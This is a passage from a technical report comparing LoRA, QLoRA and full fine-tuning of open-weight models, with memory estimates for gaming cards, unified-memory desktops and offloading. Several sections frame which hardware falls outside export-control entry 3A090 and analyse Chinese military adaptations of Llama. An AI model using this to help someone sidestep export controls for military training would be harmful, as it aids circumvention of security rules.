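The broadest replication is from Baseten, another company that sells AI infrastructure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine dense models of 0.6B to 32B parameters on four customer datasets, with 5,000 examples per run. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA's loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

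They also tested three MoE models:

- On a 30B model, LoRA achieved 97–100% of full fine-tuning's improvement.
- On an 80B model, the two methods came within 0.003 nats of each other once full fine-tuning had a suitable learning rate. A nat is the unit of loss, and a difference of 0.01 means about 1% more or less probability for the correct token.
- On a 235B model, the difference was 0.002–0.016 nats.

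The 235B result is the best evidence here that LoRA still works on large MoE models, though that model is less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3. The adapters were also big, and at rank 64 on every expert, the 30B model's adapter had 2.6B parameters, which would take 42 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. On the dense 4B and 8B models, rank 32 was nearly as good as rank 64, and rank 128 added almost nothing.

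The 98% figure describes loss, not how well the model did the customer's task. O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower loss got better scores from an AI judge, but they checked this separately for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. Two models trained by different methods could still have the same loss and behave differently.

Older comparisons that scored answers found small but real gaps. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews a 2022 comparison that used 10 to 20 random seeds and chose models on separate data. In that comparison, LoRA trailed by 0.7–1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

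When training on 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and that a higher rank didn't help. This is a problem for machines that keep the weights in host memory, because they need large batches to make up for a slow PCIe link.

### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines explain LoRA's limits by comparing the information in the data with the capacity of the adapter. Earlier research found that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter if it trains for long enough. A language model's loss is typically around 1 bit per token, so memorizing a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. This gives a rough limit:

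tokens an adapter can memorize ≈ 2 × adapter parameters

The rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-72B has 210 million parameters, so it could memorize about 420 million tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, each additional billion tokens requires 8 GB of adapter state. A rank-256 adapter for the same model could memorize 6.7 billion tokens but would take 54 GB, which would raise the total memory for QLoRA from 57 GB to about 107 GB.

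The rule overestimates the capacity needed, because useful learning takes less than memorizing every token. It also overestimates the capacity available, because a short run doesn't reach 2 bits per parameter. These errors affect the result in opposite directions, so the rule gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) supports the general idea. Adapters of a fixed rank reached a limit as the amount of knowledge grew, and a higher rank raised that limit.

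Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested much larger datasets. They trained Llama-2-7B on instruction data (questions with answers) and continued its pretraining on plain code or mathematical web pages. The table gives accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, for code and on GSM8K for mathematics. The LoRA scores for code instructions are from the fourth pass over the data, and the other scores are each method's best.

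| Training data | Tokens in one pass | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 73M | 49.7% | 41.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics instructions | 103M | 64.2% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Plain code | 20B | 26.3% | – | 22.4% |
| Mathematical web pages | 14.7B | 29.3% | – | 20.3% |

The large gaps in the last two rows fit the capacity estimate. The rank-256 adapter has about 640 million parameters, so it could memorize roughly 1.3 billion tokens. Memorizing 20 billion would take an adapter with 10 billion parameters, more than the whole model has. LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens of code to do about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion.

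The first row doesn't fit as well. By the same estimate, a rank-64 adapter could hold 320 million tokens, over four times the size of the code instruction set, but it was still 8 points behind, so enough capacity doesn't guarantee a good result. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics needed a lower rank because it differs less from the text the model was already trained on.

Large reasoning datasets also seem to be difficult for LoRA. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) describes training a 7B model on 350,000 worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. No version of LoRA beat full fine-tuning, even at rank 256. If the average solution had 5,000 tokens, the dataset had 1.75 billion tokens, somewhat more than a rank-256 adapter of this model could memorize.

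These tests used 7B models. At the same rank, a bigger model has a bigger adapter, so a corpus too large for a 7B model's adapter might fit in a 1T model's. Kimi K2.5's adapter with reduced ranks on the experts has 1.36 billion parameters. By the formula, that is enough for about 2.7 billion tokens, though the tests did not check this prediction.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. Biderman and colleagues measured this with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on plain code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the two were within about a point of each other. LoRA may therefore be preferable even when memory isn't a problem, if the model must also stay good at other tasks.

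*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods change a model differently even when they reach the same accuracy. Any weight matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the existing strong directions, while LoRA often adds strong new ones that resemble none of the originals, which the paper calls intruder dimensions.

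To find out whether these intruder dimensions cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. In one case, forgetting fell by a third while accuracy on the new task dropped by only 0.1%. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting and that the model hardly needs them at full strength for the new task.

The forgetting caused by LoRA builds up over several rounds of training. In one experiment, RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the model before the next task began. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after one task but more over the whole sequence. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in a large model. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem and takes little disk space.

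### Multi-step procedures

The strongest recent evidence against LoRA comes from Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained models to follow branching customer-service procedures, such as booking a trip or handling an insurance claim. For each setting, an AI judge scored 200 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for carrying out the procedure correctly.

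| Procedure | Model | Training conversations | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 3B | 1,912 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 8B | 6,264 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 8B | 2,700 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

These datasets are small, so adapter capacity shouldn't have been a problem. The LoRA models for travel booking completed at least 95% of conversations, but often by skipping steps or ending too early. At rank 32, LoRA had a lower loss on held-out conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89), although it produced the worse model.

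Dennis and colleagues argue that LoRA's limit is structural, so better tuning couldn't have overcome it. They calculated how much of the change that full fine-tuning made to each matrix a low-rank matrix could reproduce. The best possible rank-128 version captured only 43–51% of it, measured by the sum of squares.

The calculation shows that LoRA can't copy the solution that full fine-tuning found, but it doesn't rule out a different, low-rank solution that works just as well. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the final rank alone doesn't determine task performance. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made changes with 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, yet LoRA at rank 256 matched it on code instructions.

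There are also some reasons to doubt the size of the gap:

- They used only one learning rate for LoRA. They also set α to twice the rank, which lets larger adapters take larger steps. This could explain why the travel scores fell as rank rose.
- They picked the fully fine-tuned 3B model from the point where its held-out loss was lowest. The paper doesn't say that they did this for LoRA, whose loss was lowest after 3 of the 20 passes.
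- A second AI judge gave much smaller gaps. Averaged over five criteria, the gap at rank 32 fell from 2.17 to 0.85 points for insurance and from 0.90 to 0.22 for Zoom support.

Full fine-tuning still did better on every criterion with both judges, which is a good reason to test LoRA carefully on this kind of task. The result also suggests fully fine-tuning a smaller model as an alternative. The 3B model was trained in full on a single gaming card, an RTX 5090.

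### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a single score for each attempt, so Thinking Machines argue that each attempt provides only about 1 bit of information, however many tokens it contains. Their run used about 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store that much information.

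Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in that run. With Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder dataset, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning also progressed almost identically.

Two other teams got more complicated results.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained a 1.5B model on mathematics. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.9%, while LoRA averaged 42.5% at rank 32 and 40.5% at rank 1, the same as the model scored before training. They used the same learning rate for every method, and the only other rates they tried were lower, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Rank 16 scored 43.9%, higher than rank 32, so some of these differences are probably noise.

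Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found nearly the opposite with Qwen3-8B on 5,399 hard mathematics problems. Ranks 1 and 4 did best, at 79.3%, while rank 64 reached 73.1% and rank 128 collapsed to 4.7%. With larger batches, the collapse started at a lower rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference from Thinking Machines' results to the batch size, the number of updates, the learning-rate schedule and other training details.

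Ranks 8 to 32 worked reasonably well in both studies, so they are a sensible place to start. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately, also did well in both. In the 1.5B test it beat full fine-tuning, scoring 46.6%. But *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that plain LoRA can match or beat more complex variants when the batch size is well tuned, so DoRA's advantage may not carry over to other runs.

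No adapter helps if the model almost never succeeds, because nearly all its attempts get the same score, which gives it nothing to learn from. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B stayed below 4% on Kazakov and Javat's hard problems with every adapter they report for it.

There is less evidence for long agent training, in which the model takes many actions before it gets a score. Fireworks trained an adapter on K3 to cross a small grid one move at a time without falling into a hole. It succeeded about half the time at first and almost always by the end. This shows that LoRA can teach K3 a simple sequence of actions, but Fireworks didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

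Applied Compute seems to train all of K3's parameters. Its system stores 32-bit master weights, a 32-bit gradient buffer and two 16-bit averages in host memory, and these scale with the size of the model. At 12 bytes per parameter, they take up 33.6 TB. The company apparently considers full training worth the memory, but that doesn't show that LoRA would have done worse.

### What 4-bit storage costs in quality

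Rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits introduces errors, but the adapter trains on top of the rounded model and can learn to correct some of them. Dettmers and colleagues tested this in 2023 on LLaMA models from 7B to 65B. After fine-tuning on two instruction datasets, the models averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with weights in the 4-bit NF4 format and 53.0% with 16-bit weights. With a simpler 4-bit format, they averaged 52.2%.

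Those models are old, and rounding may do more damage to newer ones. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that rounding after training harms models more when they have been trained on more data. But *QeRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 7B model in NVIDIA's 4-bit format gave about the same results as full fine-tuning on GSM8K and another mathematics test.

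K2.5 and K3 are a different case because their released experts are already in 4 bits. The AIME gain LMSYS reported came from training an adapter on K3's 4-bit files. The gain shows that 4-bit training works, but without a 16-bit run for comparison, we can't tell whether 16-bit training would have produced a larger one.

The software can still cause trouble. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes an attempt to train an adapter on a 744B model stored in 4 bits. At first, the weights alone didn't fit in the available memory.

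For a model released at higher precision, such as DeepSeek-V3, the simplest check is to run the intended test on both the released version and the 4-bit version before training. If the 4-bit version does clearly worse, the adapter has to make up that difference as well as learn the task.

### Choosing a method by purpose

A poor result can have causes other than a rank that is too low. In Thinking Machines' tests, adapters of different ranks on all layers learned at nearly the same speed at first. If LoRA is behind from the start, the cause is more likely to be the learning rate, the batch size or layers without adapters. If it keeps up for a while and then falls behind a higher-rank run, it is probably running out of capacity.

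It is therefore useful to train at two ranks, such as 16 and 64, and compare both with full fine-tuning on a small model of the same family. The comparison should use the real task and check each important step.

The token limits in the table are rough, and the new-language row is an extrapolation from results on code and mathematics. Fireworks also recommends full training for a new language or domain, continued pretraining, or many unrelated tasks at once.

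| Purpose | Method the evidence supports | Signs that the adapter is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Style or format | QLoRA, rank 16 | The format breaks on unfamiliar prompts, and less often at a higher rank |
| Narrow task, a few thousand examples | QLoRA, rank 32–64 | Progress stops while a higher-rank run keeps improving |
| Procedure with many branches | Disputed: tune LoRA carefully and compare it with full fine-tuning of a small model | Conversations sound right and finish, but skip steps |
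| Specialist field, up to about 100M tokens | LoRA or QLoRA, rank 64–256 | Scores on hard questions still rise clearly with rank |
| New language or large body of knowledge, billions of tokens | Full fine-tuning | LoRA needs several times as much text for the same score |
| Long agent training | LoRA, rank 8–32, though tests on long tasks are scarce | The model sometimes succeeds, but its average score levels off below that of a higher-rank or full run |

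Only the new-language row clearly requires full fine-tuning. For K3, that would take 19.6 TB before activations, even at 7 bytes per parameter.

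## Matching the job to gaming, workstation and unified-memory machines

An adapter is enough for most of the purposes above, and with QLoRA even a 72B model fits on a single workstation card that export-control entry 3A090 does not cover. Bigger models need several cards or a desktop computer whose CPU and GPU share one large memory.

A 24 GB card holds 24 GiB, or 25.8 GB. The driver and the training program take perhaps 1 GB before the model loads, which leaves roughly the advertised 24 GB.

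### Checking the estimates against toolmakers' figures

Two popular training programs publish memory requirements, which Unsloth lists as absolute minimums and LlamaFactory as estimates. The last column repeats the earlier totals for the Qwen2.5 models, computed with one sequence of 4,096 tokens.

| Method and model size | Unsloth | LlamaFactory | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA, 7B | 5 GB | 6 GB | 13 GB |
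| QLoRA, 14B | 8.5 GB | 12 GB | 19 GB |
| QLoRA, 30–32B | 26 GB | 24 GB | 30 GB |
| QLoRA, 70–72B | 41 GB | 48 GB | 57 GB |
| LoRA, 7B | 19 GB | 16 GB | 22 GB |
| LoRA, 14B | 33 GB | 32 GB | 37 GB |
| LoRA, 30–32B | 76 GB | 64 GB | 75 GB |
| LoRA, 70–72B | 164 GB | 160 GB | 159 GB |

The LoRA figures agree fairly well because the 16-bit weights make up most of each total. For QLoRA on a 7B model, the computed total is more than twice the published ones, mostly because it includes 7 GB for activations and logits. Computing the logits in blocks and cutting the text to 512 tokens would reduce the total to about 6.3 GB. Vocabulary size probably explains the rest of the difference. Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary tables take 2.2 GB at 16 bits, compared with 0.5 GB for Llama 2 7B's.

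Unsloth's figure of 26 GB for a 32B model looks too high. It works out to 0.81 GB per billion parameters, compared with 0.59 for 70B and 0.61 for 14B, and would rule out every 24 GB card. By the earlier formulas, Qwen2.5-32B needs about 23 GB with 2,048 tokens and logits computed in blocks, so it should just fit. Dettmers and colleagues couldn't quite fit a 33B model on a 24 GB card without paging, but their adapter had rank 64, which takes about 6 GB more than rank 16.

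For full fine-tuning, LlamaFactory lists 18 bytes per parameter in mixed precision and 8 in pure BF16. The 18-byte figure matches a program that keeps 32-bit gradients. The 8-byte figure is for storing everything in 16 bits, including both of Adam's averages. In a Red Hat (2026) example, a run on a 2B model uses 5 GB for parameters, 10 GB for optimizer state and 5 GB for gradients. This 1:2:1 split is the same whether every number has 16 bits (8 bytes per parameter) or 32 bits (16 bytes per parameter), so an estimate given without its precision can be off by a factor of two. Red Hat also multiplies its total by an overhead factor, which the other two leave out.

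Measured runs are a better check on memory needs. Hugging Face's documentation for PEFT, its adapter library, reports about 47 GB for full fine-tuning of a 3B model, close to the 48 GB calculated at 16 bytes per parameter. It reports 32 GB for LoRA on the 7B model BLOOMZ, 10 GB more than the computed figure for Qwen2.5-7B. BLOOMZ has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, so its logits alone could account for several gigabytes of the difference. Apple's documentation for MLX, its machine-learning software, includes an example of training a 7B model on a 32 GB Mac, one sequence at a time and with adapters on only four layers.

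### Single cards

The table gives the largest example model that fits on one card. Each entry is for rank-16 adapters, with a lower rank on routed experts, and one sequence of 4,096 tokens unless the table gives a shorter length. Activations are fully recomputed and logits are computed in blocks. All the named cards are outside 3A090, except possibly the RTX 6000D.

| Memory | Example cards | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
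|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | RTX 5080 | none | none | 14B |
| 24 GB | RTX 3090, 4090D, 5090D V2 | 7B, one block at a time | 7B | 32B, 2,048 tokens |
| 32 GB | RTX PRO 4500 | 7B, one block at a time | 7B | 32B |
| 48 GB | RTX A6000, RTX PRO 5000 | 7B at 5 bytes per parameter | 14B | 72B, 2,048 tokens |
| 72 GB | RTX PRO 5000 | 7B at 7 bytes per parameter | 32B | gpt-oss-120b |
| 84 GB | RTX 6000D | 14B at 5 bytes per parameter | 32B | gpt-oss-120b |

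The full fine-tuning column is the least certain because its entries depend on a very small batch. The FlashOptim run on an 8B model peaked at 113 GiB, more memory than any card in the table has. BAdam, which trains one block at a time, would also fit a 14B model on a 48 GB card and a 32B model on an 84 GB card.

Published runs support several of the other entries. The BAdam paper's 8B run used a single RTX 3090, and Dettmers and colleagues trained a 65B model on one 48 GB GPU. Dennis and colleagues trained a 3B model in full on a 32 GB RTX 5090. That would have needed 48 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so they must have used less memory per parameter. Pure BF16, at 8 bytes per parameter, would take about 24 GB.

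LlamaFactory also lists 2-bit QLoRA, which would fit a 70B model on a 24 GB card. The weights alone would take at least 17.5 GB. But two bits allow only four values per weight, and the tests that showed little loss at 4 bits don't apply to 2-bit models.

NVIDIA lists a maximum power of 300 W for both versions of the RTX PRO 5000. The larger version has 24 GB more memory, which lets it hold gpt-oss-120b with about 5 GB to spare. But a program that expands all of a layer's experts to 16 bits at once would need another 6 GB and run out of memory.

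The RTX 6000D is harder to judge. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a card with 28 memory chips and a fanless server cooler, so the stricter datacenter limits may apply to it. Club386 gives its bandwidth as 1,570 GB/s, while other reports give 1,398 GB/s. The higher number may assume that the memory runs at full speed, since seven-eighths of the RTX PRO 6000's bandwidth is 1,566 GB/s. The difference hardly affects fine-tuning, but only the lower number is under the 1,400 GB/s limit that Intel reportedly described to its Chinese customers.

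### Splitting a model across cards

There are two common ways to divide a model between cards that have no fast link. The simpler one gives each card a group of consecutive layers. Each card runs its layers and sends the result to the next, and the error signals return in the opposite direction.

This needs very little communication between cards. For one 4,096-token sequence in Qwen2.5-72B, each card passes 2 × 4,096 × 8,192 bytes, or 67 MB, to the next, which takes about 3 milliseconds over PCIe Gen4.

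The drawback is idle time, because each card has to wait for the previous one to finish. With n cards and m small batches sent through in sequence, each card is idle for a fraction (n − 1)/(m + n − 1) of the time. With four cards, that is 75% for a single batch and 16% for 16 batches. But each weight update then covers all 16 small batches, which add up to a larger batch, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning as batch size grew.

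The other method, sharding, stores a piece of every layer on every card. Each card trains on its own text. Just before a layer runs, the cards send one another the missing pieces, and afterwards they discard them. All the cards stay busy, and the memory each one needs is roughly:

(weights + adapter state) / n + activations + one layer's weights

Adding cards doesn't reduce the activation memory on each one, because each card processes its own sequence. QLoRA on the 72B model with four 24 GB cards needs 44/4 + 6.5 + 0.5, or about 18 GB per card.

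Sharding sends far more data. In the same example, each card receives three-quarters of the 41 GB of weights in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, a total of about 62 GB. That takes 2.4 seconds at 26 GB/s. The arithmetic requires six operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass, two for recomputation and two for the error signals. For one 4,096-token sequence, this takes at least 25 seconds on an RTX 3090, so the transfers add at most about 10%, and less if the program fetches the next layer while the current one runs. With 512-token sequences, the arithmetic takes only 3 seconds, and the transfers could nearly double the time. With 16-bit weights, the transfers take about 8 seconds.

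MoE models are much worse suited to sharding because they do so little arithmetic per weight. Sharding Kimi K2.5 across eight cards would send about 1,040 GB to each card per step, which takes 40 seconds at 26 GB/s, while the arithmetic for one sequence takes 11 seconds at an RTX 3090's peak speed. Splitting by layers sends only 59 MB between neighbouring cards in each direction, so it is probably the better choice for any large MoE model on PCIe.

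Programs can also cut each matrix into slices so that all the cards work on the same layer, but the cards must then combine their results several times per layer. For the 72B model on four cards, this would add about 1.9 seconds of transfers to 6.2 seconds of arithmetic per sequence. It's hard to run the transfers during the arithmetic because the next calculation needs the combined result.

Real transfers are often slower than 26 GB/s. Many desktop motherboards give a second card eight lanes or fewer, and NVIDIA's drivers generally make recent gaming cards exchange data through host memory. The RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 are partial exceptions, since an NVLink bridge can join two cards of the same model.

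The next table gives the largest model that fits on each of several cards, under the same assumptions as before. Full fine-tuning here uses ordinary Adam, at 16 bytes per parameter.

| Cards | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 24 GB | none | 32B | gpt-oss-120b |
| 8 × 24 GB | 7B | 72B, 2,048 tokens | gpt-oss-120b |
| 4 × 48 GB | 7B | 72B | gpt-oss-120b |
| 4 × 72 GB | 14B | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b |
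| 8 × 72 GB | 32B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 8 × 84 GB | 32B | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2.5, split by layers |

Kimi K2.5 barely fits in the last row. Eight of its 61 layers, with their adapters, take about 82 GB of a card's 90 GB. Sharding would fail because each card would also have to hold nearly 10 GB of incoming weights for the current layer. Eight such cards also need a server motherboard and a lot of power, about 2.4 kW for eight RTX PRO 5000s.

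The research lab Answer.AI showed in 2024 that two 24 GB gaming cards can train a QLoRA adapter on Llama 2 70B. Its example used 512-token sequences and kept part of the data in host memory, which is consistent with the estimate that two such cards have almost no memory to spare.

### Desktops with unified memory

In some desktop computers, the CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so the GPU can use far more than a gaming card holds and no data has to cross PCIe. This unified memory is slower than a graphics card's, except in the largest Macs.

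Apple (2026) introduced a Mac Studio in August with up to 512 GB of memory at 1.2 TB/s. A cheaper version with the M5 Max chip has up to 128 GB at 614 GB/s. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small computer with 64 or 128 GB at 273 GB/s. The third family uses AMD's Ryzen AI Max processors. TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026) describes a Minisforum machine with 192 GB, of which the GPU can use 160 GB. Its memory bandwidth, calculated from the specification, is 273 GB/s, the same as the Spark's.

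The Spark and the AMD machine both have a TPP well below 4,800. NVIDIA advertises 1,000 TFLOPS for the Spark at 4 bits with sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 2,000. AMD's chip reaches about 1,050 if its 131 TOPS are 8-bit operations. Apple's announcement doesn't include the peak arithmetic speed needed to calculate the Mac Studio's TPP.

The table uses the earlier memory assumptions, with ordinary Adam for full fine-tuning. The Mac figures are based on the GPU using up to three-quarters of the memory, roughly the default limit in macOS, which the user can raise.

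| Machine | Price | Price per GB | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, 64 GB | $4,999 | $78 | none | 14B | 72B |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $6,995 | $55 | none | 32B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Minisforum with AMD chip, 192 GB | $7,399 | $39 | 7B | 72B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Mac Studio, 256 GB | $10,799 | $42 | 7B | 72B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | $22,299 | $44 | 14B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3 |

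These machines cost much less per GB of memory than workstation cards. Club386 reports a price of about $26,000 for a workstation with two RTX 6000Ds, or $155 per GB of GPU memory. But the cards do arithmetic much faster, so a job that fits on either will finish much sooner on the cards.

Training software exists for all three families. NVIDIA's *One interface for supervised, RLHF, and parameter-efficient training* gives instructions for running LlamaFactory with LoRA, QLoRA and full fine-tuning, and AMD's *Fine-Tuning LLMs with LLaMA Factory* covers LoRA on AMD hardware. Apple says MLX can fine-tune models on the Mac, and Unsloth's Studio also supports training there. NVIDIA has published Spark results for full fine-tuning of a 3B model, LoRA on an 8B model and QLoRA on a 70B model, all within the computed limits.

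Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 with QLoRA needs 628 GB, more than any single machine in the table has. Even running a model of this size leaves little memory to spare. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* reports that Meta's 816B model Muse Spark Open takes 493 GB in 4-bit form. Apple's machine-learning team says the model can't fit on one 512 GB Mac once working memory is included.

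Owners can link several machines. Two 512 GB Macs, which cost about $45,000, have enough memory for QLoRA on K2.5, and four, at about $89,000, could just about hold K3's 1,605 GB. These estimates cover only memory capacity. Training across the machines would also need software that splits the model and its adapter between them. Apple describes such clusters as a way to run models, and reports that four machines are up to three times as fast as one. The links are also slow. Thunderbolt 5 carries at most 120 gigabits per second (15 GB/s), while the Spark's network ports carry 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s), about the same as PCIe Gen4.

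NVIDIA's DGX Station desktop has 748 GB of combined memory and costs almost $91,100, according to TechRadar. Its GB300 chip is far above the 3A090 threshold, so it doesn't suit someone who needs hardware that isn't export-controlled.

### The memory shortage

Prices for these machines have risen sharply because of a worldwide memory shortage. In March 2025, a Mac Studio with 512 GB cost $9,499. According to TechRadar, Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256 GB one by May, so for several months the largest Mac Studio it sold had 96 GB. The 512 GB option returned in the autumn with the new chip, at more than twice the old price. Upgrading from 96 to 512 GB now costs about $37 per GB, up from less than $10. Buyers who ordered in early November faced a wait of several weeks.

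The DGX Spark launched at $3,999 with 128 GB of memory. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, reports that this version now costs $6,995 and that NVIDIA's partners have added a 64 GB version at $4,999, which is $1,000 more than the 128 GB version cost at launch.

Gaming cards may also become more expensive. TechRadar's *This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs* reports that the laptop maker XMG raised its prices as notebook memory approached six times its earlier cost, and that NVIDIA's GPUs could also be affected.

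### Hardware in documented adaptations

ChatBIT, a Chinese system that answers questions about military intelligence, is the best-known military adaptation of an open-weight model. Six researchers from three institutions built it on Meta's Llama, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), which carries a Reuters report. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces.

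Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records they collected online, according to the abstract of the original paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. They report that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Dawn calls the base model Llama 2 13B, a later version, but the two are the same size and need about the same memory.

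The ChatBIT paper's abstract doesn't name the hardware or the fine-tuning method. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, calls LoRA a crucial technique for adapting Llama and cites the ChatBIT paper in that passage, which suggests but doesn't establish that the team used LoRA. Cheung doesn't name the hardware either.

With 2,048-token sequences, QLoRA on a 13B model of this kind takes about 10 GB, which fits on a 16 GB gaming card. LoRA takes about 29 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card. Ordinary full fine-tuning takes 208 GB before activations, which would need three 80 GB A100s or five 48 GB workstation cards. ChatBIT therefore didn't need controlled chips for their memory, whichever method the team chose, though the team may still have used them.

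Cheung describes two other Chinese military projects whose hardware is undisclosed. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, where it raised reward scores by about 25–31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO studied Llama 2 for simulated forces, and an illustration from their paper shows a training loop for the 70B version. One 48 GB card could have been enough if they fine-tuned it with QLoRA, while full fine-tuning would have taken 1,120 GB of memory.

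A specialized system may not have required any training. *艾武大模型+* (Cui, 2024) describes a Chinese military system called Aiwu and lists both prompt engineering and a specialist text collection among its keywords. Prompt engineering changes only the instructions a model receives, so it needs no memory for gradients or optimizer state.

Civilian projects tend to disclose more. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* covers adapters for financial tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, whose 16-bit weights take 16.06 GB. Each run cost about $15–17 at $0.26 per GPU-hour, or 56–64 GPU-hours. H100s usually rent for several times that hourly rate, so these runs probably used gaming or workstation cards.

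## Keeping the model in system memory or on disk

A gaming card can also train a model far too big for its own memory. With offloading, the model stays in system memory or on disk, and the GPU holds only the part it is working on. The limit is then the amount of system memory, which costs much less per gigabyte than GPU memory and doesn't fall under entry 3A090.

### From ZeRO-Offload to layer streaming

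The approach became widely used with ZeRO-Offload and ZeRO-Infinity, two 2021 systems in Microsoft's DeepSpeed training software. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ZeRO-Offload works. Host memory holds the optimizer state. At the start of each step, the CPU copies the latest weights to the GPU, which runs the forward and backward passes and sends the gradients back. The CPU then runs the optimizer.

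This moves the biggest item off the GPU, but the GPU must still hold the 16-bit weights and gradients. Together these take 4 bytes per parameter, so a model with about 6B parameters would fill a 24 GB card. ZeRO-Infinity can also move data to disk. When Yang and Wen tested current versions of both systems on an RTX 4090, ZeRO-Offload could train an 8B model, but neither system could train a 14B one.

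Both systems also leave the GPU idle while it waits for data or for the CPU. Yao and colleagues found that the GPU was idle about a third of the time when training GPT-2 with ZeRO-Offload. Their system, MemFerry, lets the GPU read some layers directly from host memory while it copies others, and trains up to 1.68 times as fast. On Huawei's CloudMatrix384, MemFerry cut the time per step by up to 20.7% compared with DeepSpeed, so offloading isn't tied to NVIDIA hardware.

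### One layer at a time

MegaTrain and SlideFormer, the system that Yang and Wen built, go further and keep only a layer or two on the GPU. A step in MegaTrain works like this:

1. Host memory holds all the weights and the optimizer state. The GPU starts without any of the model.
2. The program copies the first layer's weights into a buffer on the GPU. While the GPU computes that layer, the second layer's weights arrive in another buffer.
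3. When the GPU finishes a layer, the program discards the weights and reuses the buffer. It saves activations only at every few layers.
4. After the last layer, the GPU computes the loss and starts the backward pass with the last block of layers. The program loads the block's weights again and recomputes its activations from the nearest saved point.
5. The GPU then goes through the block in reverse. The program loads each layer's weights once more, and the GPU computes the gradients and sends them to host memory.
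6. The CPU applies Adam to the returned gradients while the GPU works on earlier layers.

The CPU updates the parameters because Adam needs little arithmetic but a lot of data. Updating them on the GPU would require moving Adam's two averages, 8 bytes per parameter, across PCIe in both directions at every step.

With this design, GPU memory depends on the size of the largest layer, not the number of layers. Yuan and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of layers from 28 (7.6B parameters) to 180 (43B). The GPU memory allocated for the model stayed at 3.83 GB, and speed fell by only 20%, from 284 to 227 TFLOPS. Making the layers five times as wide raised the allocation to 53.62 GB.

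Yuan, Sun and Ye (2026), in *Horizon-LM*, described the same design earlier, with largely the same measurements, so their paper isn't independent evidence. It gives the limit as a formula:

GPU memory ≤ c₁ × largest layer + c₂ × K × largest layer's activations + workspace

Here K is the number of layers between saved points, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that allow for buffers.

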